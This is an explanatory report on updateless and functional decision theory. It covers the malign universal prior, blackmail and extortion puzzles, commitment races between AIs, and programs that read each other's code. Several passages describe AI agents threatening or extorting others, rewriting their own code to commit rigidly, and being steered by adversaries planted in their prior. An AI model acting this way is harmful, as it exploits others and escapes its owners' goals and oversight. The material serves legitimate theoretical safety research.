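The policy-honoring machine now makes rainbows even after it has learned that humans value puppies. A commenter on Demski's post thought this was correct, because if neither hypothesis makes the value of puppies or rainbows depend on which world they are made in, the machine may as well make whichever takes fewer resources. That seems right if the even odds mean that humans want a bit of both. But if the odds only express the designers' ignorance, the machine is ignoring what it has learned about human values.

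Demski's remedy treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do, and the machine looks for a policy that improves on it for every hypothesis. Among such policies, it picks the one that maximizes

the product, over all hypotheses *h*, of U(*h*, π) − U(*h*, fallback).

In the example, any change from the fallback that improves the outcome under one hypothesis worsens it under the other, so the machine makes puppies for people who value puppies.

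Bargaining can also limit repeated losses. In Demski's toy calculation, Omega visits an agent with $500 five times, always about the same coin flip. An agent that maximizes expected money pays every time and ends up with nothing on tails. An agent that maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails pays only twice, which leaves it with $20,500 on heads or $300 on tails.

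Demski acknowledges a serious weakness in the scheme. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that anything good under one is equally bad under the other, no policy can improve on the fallback under both. At least one factor in the product is then zero, and the machine becomes indifferent between the fallback and policies that would be better under every other hypothesis. An adversary could cause this failure by getting one such pair into the prior, but a very broad prior already contains an opposite for every hypothesis.

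### Adversaries inside the universal prior

Philosophers invented the strange beings discussed so far, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a universal prior would contain real schemers. A universal prior, which is used in Solomonoff induction, includes every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument roughly as follows. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of these universes. The inhabitants may work out that their universe is simple and that agents elsewhere use a universal prior to make important decisions. They then make some easily described part of their universe, such as one cell that a program reads at regular intervals, display exactly what such an agent observes. The program that describes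 their universe now predicts the agent's observations, so the agent gives it more weight. When the agent faces a decision the inhabitants care about, they change the display, which changes the agent's forecast.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn hostile without containing an instruction to turn hostile, so it need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants produce both the correct predictions and the later hostile behavior. He guesses that specifying a universe with intelligent life takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, while specifying the circumstances of an important decision takes about a million. He also doesn't expect the inhabitants of rival universes to cancel out each other's influence. One simple universe might dominate any given decision, or a hundred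 equally powerful ones could each intervene with a 1% chance.

The argument depends on many assumptions, which Cole Wyeth, a former skeptic, lists in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). The schemers' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other universes, and they may need to coordinate with rivals. The target's universe must also be computable, and the target must be able to reason about the schemers, because otherwise it can't respond to what they want. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't strictly use it or simulate anyone who does. They would have to use approximations, and so would any agent that people could build.

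Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but his best guess is that the universal prior is not malign in practice. One reason is that the schemers' hypothesis loses weight whenever an important moment passes and nothing strange happens.

This reassurance applies only to updateful agents. A policy-honoring agent keeps the weights it started with, so schemers don't need to imitate its observations for years. Like the lizards, they can reward the agent in their own world for what it would do in ours. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), Wyeth describes such an agent as paying a tax to universes that its designers know are not their own, and calls it "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior".

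A commenter on Wyeth's earlier post suggested that a better decision theory might solve the problem, because schemers gain nothing by trying to influence an agent whose policy is to ignore them. Another commenter replied that the agent needs a model of its situation before it can reason like this, and that the model comes from the same prior. Both points seem correct but incomplete to me. The policy deters schemers only if the prior describes them as responding to it.

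### Open-minded updatelessness

If the prior is the problem, one remedy is to let the agent revise it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent that has failed to think of some possibility. When the agent does think of it, it asks what prior it should have had at the start, had it been aware of this possibility. It then switches to the best policy by that prior that is compatible with what it has already done. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent doesn't raise or lower probabilities to fit its observations. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new possibility and keep its old policy.

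One example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor forecasts Alice's policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves to avoid it, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it forecasts that she will go straight whatever it does, so always going straight is her best policy against it. But there may also be crazy predictors, which never swerve. If *p* is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, always going straight has an expected payoff of −10*p*, while swerving whenever the predictor goes straight has a payoff of −1. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if *p* is greater than 1/10.

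Now suppose Alice first thinks of crazy predictors when she sees the other car coming straight at her. If she decides that she should have given them a probability above 1/10 from the start, she swerves. A normal predictor can foresee this, so it goes straight to make her think of crazy predictors. It would have swerved if she had been closed to new hypotheses.

Open-mindedness therefore does make the agent open to manipulation again. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always follow the best policy by the revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They define a version that returns to the old policy whenever revising would make the agent exploitable, but they prefer the exploitable version because the other one crashes into crazy predictors. If half of all predictors are crazy, Alice loses 1 per game by being ready to swerve and an average of 5 by never swerving. If only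 one in 100 is crazy, she still loses 1 by being ready to swerve but an average of only 0.1 by never swerving, and normal predictors gain from her mistaken estimate.

How easily an adversary can manipulate the agent depends on how much probability the agent gives to a new hypothesis. An agent that divides probability equally among the possibilities it has thought of would give crazy predictors one half as soon as it heard of them, so an adversary could manipulate it just by mentioning them. An agent that asked how often such predictors are likely to arise would be harder to fool. Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new possibilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an earlier method of adding hypotheses midway loses the usual guarantee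 that a learner will converge on the truth, and they offer a forward-looking method that preserves a version of it.

Revising the prior for new possibilities doesn't get rid of the lizards if the agent considered them possible from the start. To handle this case, Demski suggests an agent that updates with a delay. It always chooses its policy using the beliefs it held some time ago, and that reference point keeps moving forward, so every fact eventually counts in full. Such an agent would pay Omega a few times over the same coin and then stop. Wyeth's simpler proposal is that an agent should keep updating at least until it knows as much as its designers, and only then begin to honor policies. It would then give no weight to worlds the designers had already ruled out, and it would be less likely to commit early because of a poor prior.

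The usual objection to any updating is that the agent would foresee it and rewrite itself to prevent it. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own design either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several versions of updateless decision theory preserve themselves.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

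Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of pi that the agent hasn't calculated. To honor its policy after learning the digit, the agent has to give weight to an impossible world in which the digit is different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether this makes sense.

The post considers an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by combining the results of a vast number of calculations. Omega pays the reasoner $2 if a certain digit of pi is 1, provided that the reasoner would have paid $1 if the digit were 0. Omega therefore has to work out what the reasoner would do if the digit were 0. But the reasoner calculates pi in countless ways, including some that are encrypted and some that check for errors. To deceive it about one digit, Omega would have to falsify everything connected with that digit, and eventually all of mathematics.

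If Omega alters only the calculations it can find, it is tampering with the reasoner's prior, and the result depends on details unrelated to the choice. Suppose the digit is really 1. If Omega misses a reasoner's calculations, that reasoner still believes the digit is 1 inside Omega's simulation. It agrees to pay because it expects never to have to, and it collects the $2. Another reasoner, whose calculations Omega has altered, believes the digit is 0, refuses, and gets nothing. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, and that such puzzles are more about controlling what a predictor computes than about caring for impossible worlds.

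It also shows that a policy-honoring agent can gain by learning some facts before it chooses a policy. Suppose that a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega applies the same $2 and $1 terms to the second bit. An agent that always pays makes 50 cents on average. An agent that looks at the first bit and pays only if it is 1 makes

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents.

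This works only if Omega holds the first bit fixed when it imagines a different second bit. If Omega changes both, the agent does better by choosing its policy without looking. The post recommends updating on everything the predictor will hold fixed and choosing a policy for the rest. To do this, the agent must know how the predictor imagines the alternatives.

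## Blackmail of an agent whose response can be predicted

A blackmailer can tell the agent the truth about what she has done and what will happen if it refuses, and still get its money if she correctly predicted that it would pay. Since the agent cannot protect itself by catching a lie, its main protection is her expectation that it would refuse.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who holds information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, can't be stopped and will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Because she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she first forecasts what the agent would do on receiving a blackmail letter. She runs the program only if she forecasts payment, and in the basic version of the case her forecast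 is always right.

An updateful agent that opens the letter knows that the program is running. It will lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, which is why she chose the agent as a victim. Before she made her forecast, the agent would gladly have paid for a device that forced it to refuse.

A policy-honoring agent compares the policies of paying and refusing as they looked before any letter came. If its policy is to pay, the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If its policy is to refuse, she foresees that and doesn't run it, and the agent loses nothing. So the agent's policy is to refuse, and a perfect predictor never writes to it, which gives it the benefit of the device without having to buy one.

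The agent's resolve matters more when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose that she wrongly forecasts payment for 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses an average of $900, which is less than the $1,000 that a payer loses every time. The policy-honoring agent therefore refuses even with a real letter in its hand, knowing that the forecast was wrong and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing loses an average of $1,100, and the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares's paper has 0.011% here, evidently a misprint, since refusing would then lose only $110.)

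### When refusing is the better policy

The condition for defying an AI that threatens simulated copies applies to blackmail too. If a blackmailer threatens payers with probability *a* and refusers with probability *b*, and carries out every threat that fails, as the program does, the agent should refuse only if

*b* × harm < *a* × demand.

In other words, refusing has to make threats rarer by a factor greater than the harm divided by the demand. In mechanical blackmail that factor is 1,000. Suppose that the blackmailer is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and threatens every agent she expects to pay:

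| Accuracy of the forecast | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 | Pay |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 | Pay |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 | Pay, by $1 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 | Refuse |

A 99% accurate predictor was more than accurate enough to make honoring a policy worthwhile for the hitchhiker in the desert, but it is not nearly accurate enough here, because a refuser loses 1,000 times as much from each wrong forecast as a payer loses.

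Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to extortion among the advantages of their theory, but by their own calculation it depends on how large the demand is compared with the harm. When the demand is relatively large, refusing is the better policy even against a mediocre predictor. In the computer virus case that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the demand is $100 million and the harm is $150 million, so refusing is better if it makes threats more than 1.5 times rarer. This requires a predictor with an accuracy above 60%.

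A blackmailer who understands this will keep her demands modest. If the agent believes that she is 99% accurate and that the harm would be $1,000,000, it will pay any demand below about $10,100. Paying is correct by the agent's own prior, but if she would in fact leave a known refuser alone, she is exploiting the agent's overestimate of *b*.

Whether she would leave it alone depends on what a failed threat costs her. The following estimate does not come from the literature. In mechanical blackmail she gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so she needs odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that it will pay. A forecast of payment with 99% accuracy multiplies the odds by 99, so the odds before the forecast must be at least about 10 to 1, which means that about 91% of her potential victims would pay. If fewer would, a blackmailer who calculates correctly threatens nobody,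 and the payers are as safe as the refusers. A single agent hardly changes this percentage, but an AI system that runs in thousands of copies might.

Refusing gives the agent no protection if a failed threat costs the blackmailer only $1 and half of her potential victims would pay. Even an agent that she expects to refuse then has a 1% chance of paying, which is worth $10 to her, while her expected loss from a failed threat is 99 cents. She therefore threatens everyone, so *a* and *b* are both 1. The agent should pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, unless enough of its potential blackmailers face higher costs or refusing only part of the time is enough.

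Refusal also fails to deter a blackmailer whose forecast doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. A blackmailer who picks victims by nationality is just as likely to threaten a Scot who would refuse as one who would pay. Then *a* equals *b*, and a policy-honoring agent pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm.

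### XOR blackmail

An honest predictor can also make money from an agent without threatening it. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, the agent has heard a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter from her. The letter says that she sends it only if exactly one of two things is true, a condition logicians call "XOR": the house has no termites and the agent will pay her $1,000, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay.

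| Agent's policy | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter arrives; agent loses $1,000 | No letter; agent loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter; agent loses nothing | Letter arrives; agent loses $1,000,000 |

Paying does nothing about termites. It only means that the letter arrives at a clean house, where the agent pays $1,000 for nothing.

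Whether an agent pays depends on how it evaluates its acts. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that it would be happiest to learn it had taken. After the agent reads the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites and refusing would prove that it does, so the agent pays. Under causal decision theory, the leading academic theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause. It refuses because paying would not affect whether the house has termites. A policy-honoring agent also refuses, because its policy affects the cases in which the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Even an evidential agent would refuse if it chose its policy before the letter came, because its choice at that point would not be evidence about termites.

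In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, an AI that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender asks for $100 million. An AI that refuses loses an average of $0.6 million to scandals. An AI that pays loses the same amount to scandals and also hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without one, for an average total loss of $100.2 million.

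Defenders of evidential theory often argue that an agent with enough self-knowledge will not treat its own acts as news about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the evidential agent pays here even if it knows itself perfectly. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis complained that evidential theory recommends "managing the news", meaning choosing acts because they are good signs. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right but chose the wrong example. He relied on Newcomb's problem, the version of the two-box puzzle in which the agent can't see into the second box, and several rival theories agree with evidential theory about it. The termite letter avoids this weakness because causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay.

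In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the case is not what people normally mean by blackmail. The letter contains no threat, since the sender did not put the termites there and will do nothing if the agent refuses. A rule against giving in to threats would therefore not protect an evidential agent from the letter.

### Schwarz's one-dollar demand

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, imagines someone whose indiscretion will ruin them unless they pay a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing sends no signal. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, so it is irrelevant to the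 victim that people who refuse rarely receive such demands.

In 2022, a commenter replied that a policy-honoring agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough, and that the theory determines how small. Schwarz answered that there is still some level of reliability at which the agent would refuse to pay $1. Both are right: if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only if it makes threats more than a million times rarer. Among a million people who each meet a blackmailer that reliable, a policy of refusing saves about $1 each and ruins fewer than one person on average, and Schwarz is asking what that person should do.

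He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he disputes that refusers do better. Among people already facing a demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes the demands they never receive. These two comparisons use the first and second measures of exploitation from the beginning of this report, the loss in the branch that happened and the expected loss judged by the prior.

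One defender argued in 2019 that refusers still win overall because the situations in which they do worse are less likely than those in which they do better. For that to follow, the bad situations must be rare enough to outweigh how much worse ruin is than losing a dollar. Schwarz accepted that purely selfish refusers often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came about. This may be a fair way to judge rationality, but it measures exploitability poorly because a blackmailer chooses which problems her victims face.

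Another defender suggested that the person reading the demand might exist only as part of the blackmailer's forecast, and that refusing makes this more likely. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The suggestion has some force for a program that the blackmailer may be running as a test, but much less for a person whose behavior she has merely guessed.

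Schwarz also argues that an agent's success depends on its environment. If someone sets out to punish followers of functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise to build another kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory wins everywhere. They claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand, though they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. This restriction excludes the punisher, who isn't exploiting anyone in the sense used here if he gains nothing from the punishment. But it also excludes a blackmailer who exploits an agent by profiting from its mistaken beliefs.

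### An agent with a vengeful streak

Schwarz would protect an agent by changing what it wants. If the agent is so proud that it would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than pay, then ordinary causal reasoning favors refusing, and anyone who knows this will not blackmail it. In mechanical blackmail, the agent would have to value revenge at more than $999,000.

Valuing revenge protects an agent against a good predictor and requires no unusual decision theory. But a taste for revenge doesn't adjust to the blackmailer's accuracy. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the vengeful agent still refuses and loses an average of $10,000, while a policy-honoring agent pays and loses $990. An agent that values revenge for its own sake may also take it when it deters nobody.

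The 2022 commenter objected that this approach blurs the distinction between goals and strategies. If designers can repair a bad decision theory by adding new desires, they can no longer tell which theories are bad. This matters little to someone who only wants an agent that works. It matters more if the agent is supposed to serve its owner's goals, because the owner may not want revenge regardless of the consequences.

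### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection involves a different sort of prediction. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and taking the empty right box costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she forecast that the agent would take the right box. If she had forecast that it would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone else.

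An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box and burns to death. The calculation is the same as for blackmail, with $100 as the demand and death as the harm. If the agent values its life at $10 million, a policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of $10^-17, compared with about $100 for taking the right one.

MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should satisfy. It says that an agent who is certain of its situation and of each act's result should take the act with the best result. Abram Demski replied in a comment, judging policies by their expected value under the prior, which makes taking the left box correct. He added that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, because that procedure determines the probabilities. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the rescued hitchhiker should also refuse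 to pay the driver, so anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected the principle in its general form.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill says the predictor simulated the agent, but not what the simulated agent saw in the left box. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, the real agent's policy can be to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. An agent with this policy that sees a bomb knows that the forecast was wrong, and it can safely take the right box. The agent takes the left box and burns only if the simulated agent saw a bomb.

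*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) attributes objections like MacAskill's to neglect of a stated assumption, that the forecast and the choice depend on the same decision procedure. But a real agent would have to judge how likely this assumption was to be true. If it values its life at $10 million and thinks there is more than one chance in 100,000 that the supposed predictor puts bombs in boxes whatever she forecasts, its best policy is to pay the $100. The bomb case therefore gives little reason to expect a policy-honoring agent with a sensible prior to behave so strangely, though it does show that such an agent's life could depend on its estimate of a very small probability.

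MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and agents separately. Paying a blackmailer can be the right act even if the right kind of agent to be is one that refuses. A designer could accept this and still build an agent that refuses, so the disagreement is narrower in practice than it looks.

An agent that can rewrite itself may still be open to blackmail, because causal reasoning can also lead it to choose badly what kind of agent to become. Soares and Fallenstein imagine that the researcher with the virus bases her forecast on a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. The agent learns of the theft and can rewrite itself as a refuser before she decides whether to threaten it. If it reasons causally, it treats the stolen copy's behavior as outside its control. It concludes that a rewrite would not prevent the threat, and would make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million if the threat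 came. It therefore declines, and in one version of the problem it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A designer can prevent this by making the agent a refuser from the start, so that the stolen code already refuses.

### Threat-ignorers and threat-fulfillers

Derek Parfit discussed similar agents in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a world in which people could see each other's dispositions. He argued that it would probably be best for each person there to become a "trustworthy threat-ignorer". Trustworthy people could join agreements that require later sacrifices, and people who ignored threats would not become the slaves of "threat-fulfillers", who carry out their threats whatever the cost to themselves.

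Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes how this can go wrong. Two transparent people live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and plans to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other manages to become a threat-ignorer, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition one had good reason to acquire, the threat-ignorer should refuse to give him the coconut, even though both of them will die.

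The inequality for refusing should compare death with everything the threat-fulfiller would take over a lifetime of threats. It is easy to count only one coconut, but someone who gives in to every threat loses much more than that. Schwarz rules out these further losses by stipulating that his victim will never face another demand, which is partly why paying $1 seems so obviously right.

If an agent has a policy of ignoring threats, should it carry out threats of its own? Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, uses two stories about farmers to address this question. In one, a farmer needs help with his harvest next week and can return the favor a week later. He is about to retire to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning the favor after he has been helped. But his neighbor will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will return it, and she can tell whether he is sincere. Gauthier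 argues that it is rational for the farmer to give this assurance and keep it, because he ends up better off than if he had never given it.

In the other story, two farmers have always shared the upkeep of a lane. The first plans to stop contributing, since the second needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The second threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it, because he would rather maintain the lane alone than have no lane. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational by the same test that supports keeping the assurance, and a rational farmer who knows this can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier admits that this argument undercuts his earlier defense of deterrence. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory endorsed both assurances and threats to retaliate, while his 1994 theory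 endorsed only assurances.

The same test seems to count against keeping the coconut. The islander's resolve has failed to deter the threat, and sticking to it will get the islander killed, which is presumably worse than the slavery it was meant to prevent. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat was rational but later revised his view.

A policy-honoring agent, as this report defines it, averages over the branches in which a threat works and those in which it fails, rather than using Gauthier's test. Suppose a successful threat would save the farmer $250 and carrying out a failed one would cost him $1,000. A policy of threatening and following through is then worthwhile if the threat has more than an 80% chance of working. If the threat fails, the agent lets the lane decay for the same reason it refuses to pay a blackmailer who misjudged it.

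An agent that honors its policies may therefore make threats as well as resist them. Whether it does depends on how many targets it expects to give in, and a threat against a target known to refuse is not worth making. When two such agents meet, each would like to settle its policy first, so that the other has to take that policy as given.

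## Committing first and reading the other side's policy

Suppose two drivers play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, so that each loses 1 by swerving, 10 in a crash and nothing otherwise. If Alice throws her steering wheel out the window and Bob sees her do it, he can only choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so he swerves. Bob can foresee this, so he would like to throw his out first.

### The commitment race

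In 2019, the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this contest a "commitment race". He had in mind agents that care only about the consequences of their acts, not about how they came to face those consequences. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in, and gives in to any threat it believes. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely controls the other.

But both drivers can commit before either knows that the other has. Let *p* be Alice's estimate of the probability that Bob has already committed to going straight. If she commits, she loses 10*p* on average. If she waits, she expects Bob to commit first, so she will swerve and lose 1. Committing therefore looks better whenever *p* is below 1/10. Suppose both drivers put *p* at 5%. Each expects to lose 0.5 by committing and 1 by waiting, so both commit, and both lose 10. Their mistake was in their estimates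 of *p*, which were too low because neither foresaw that the other would reason the same way.

Better forecasts prevent most of the crashes but don't make the race worthwhile. If neither driver has an advantage and both forecast correctly, each goes straight one time in ten. They crash in 1 of every 100 meetings, and each loses an average of 1, the same as they would have lost by always swerving.

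An agent goes first, in this sense, if it fixes its policy without responding to the other's policy, and the other then responds to it. Alice can commit a day after Bob and still be first, if Bob predicted what she would do and adapted to it. Even thinking is therefore risky, because an agent that works out what its opponent will probably do may find that its own best response is to yield. This gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much. Kokotajlo points out that such agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

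One objection is that people rarely ruin each other this way. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she couldn't have carried it out. An AI could commit itself by editing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person and care less about its reputation. Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before it's too late" would also fall for other silly arguments, which would make it too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but would not count on it.

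For an updateful agent that can rewrite itself, becoming policy-honoring means making many commitments at once, so the race to commit first pushes it to do so early. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

### Responsiveness and exploitability

A cautious driver might watch the other car and go straight only if it swerves. This policy never causes a crash, but anyone who knows about it will go straight, and the cautious driver will lose 1 every time. A driver who always goes straight can't be exploited this way but will crash into anyone who does the same. Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that this trade-off is fundamental. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its situation, but others can exploit that dependence.

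The agent has to decide in advance, using only its prior, how far its acts may depend on later information. Soto argues that it can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would itself depend on the facts, so others could exploit it in the same way. If the decision didn't depend on them, the agent would not really be using what it had learned.

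In Chicken, an agent whose prior is that 5% of opponents never swerve goes straight, while one whose prior is 20% is ready to yield. The first agent wins against the second but crashes against another agent like itself.

Yudkowsky disputed the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, such an agent responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't hurt it unless someone sets out to punish it for learning. Soto agreed that learning is harmless in itself, but argued that the earlier self has to decide which acts may depend on which facts, that no rule for doing this is right for every prior, and that agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash.

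A commenter proposed that an agent should choose its policy as if it had observed nothing, but let its acts depend on anything it calculates. Thinking harder would then never be a disadvantage. Soto replied that other agents might not follow this rule if they saw a benefit in breaking it.

It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Soto compares a rigid agent to a gambler who stakes everything on his first estimate, which works very well if most opponents yield and is disastrous if they don't. A responsive agent avoids disaster but may gradually lose its resources to agents that exploit it.

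### Can an agent make it pointless to move first?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In his view, a sound agent would not let anyone profit by making an unfair demand early. For example, it could accept unfair demands just rarely enough that the other side would earn more on average by making a fair offer. Yudkowsky is also suspicious of any theory in which the agent that thinks less wins. He developed a forerunner of functional decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to betray each other, and he recommends the same doubt about commitment races.

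This reply works against opponents who choose their demands by forecasting the response. One of Kokotajlo's critics pointed out that some opponents may instead have fixed their demands before learning whom they would face, reasoning that anyone who compromises loses bargaining power. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, just as a rock can't, although others may still harm it. That fits the definition of exploitation used here, since nobody profits from a crash. But the agent still loses 10, and its owner may mind that loss just as much as if someone had profited from it.

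A policy of rejecting unfair demands also requires a standard of fairness, and agents may adopt different ones. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies but base their definitions of bullying on different solutions from bargaining theory. To add illustrative numbers to his example, suppose they have to divide 100 units of a resource, and the second AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each AI 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first AI insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands add up to 117, so each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

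Nobody in this debate claims to have a general solution. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. He thinks the solution may be a messy mixture of racing and trading, with every agent trying to be as clever as it can. Yudkowsky replied that he too sees a structural problem he can't resolve, and that he was only describing what a solution should look like.

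Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to cope, but he is less sure about the AIs that people will build. Standard accounts of rationality recommend the best response to whatever the opponent does, so an opponent gains by moving first. He suggests that an AI might delay thinking about what hostile agents will commit to until it has found good ways to bargain. It might also learn to recognize exploitation and refuse to take part, as people do with the help of norms.

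Soto has seen no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would settle on compatible ideas of fairness. Greater intelligence helps an agent beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Smarter agents may find better ways to cheat as well as to cooperate.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey, warns that agents unable to make credible commitments miss out on deals that would benefit everyone, while agents able to make them may use them for threats and extortion, or bind themselves rigidly to a mistake. Its proposed remedies include keeping humans involved, limiting the power to commit, and letting agents inspect or simulate each other. Limiting commitment would slow the race to commit first, but it would also prevent the hitchhiker in the desert from making the credible promise he needs to be rescued. Inspection might do better,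 since two agents that can read each other's policies can each make cooperation conditional on the other's.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this idea in 2004 for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim loses 1. The program CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it get 2 each, and a player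 who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 0. Neither player needs to move first. The weakness is that two versions that behave identically will defect against each other if their code differs by a single character.

Proof-based cooperation removes this weakness. A program called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it can prove, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each must prove that the other will find a proof. Löb's theorem in mathematical logic shows that this seemingly circular task is possible. It says that if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then it can prove the statement. A proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy would make it cooperate, so such a proof exists. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues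 showed that the copies find it if the length limit is large enough. No opponent can exploit DupocBot while it sees the opponent's real code, because a sound system proves only true statements.

CupodBot, which has the opposite default, is less safe. It cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, and it turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, losing 1 even though it could read DupocBot's code.

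Such proofs are hard to find for arbitrary programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### Paying to simulate the other side

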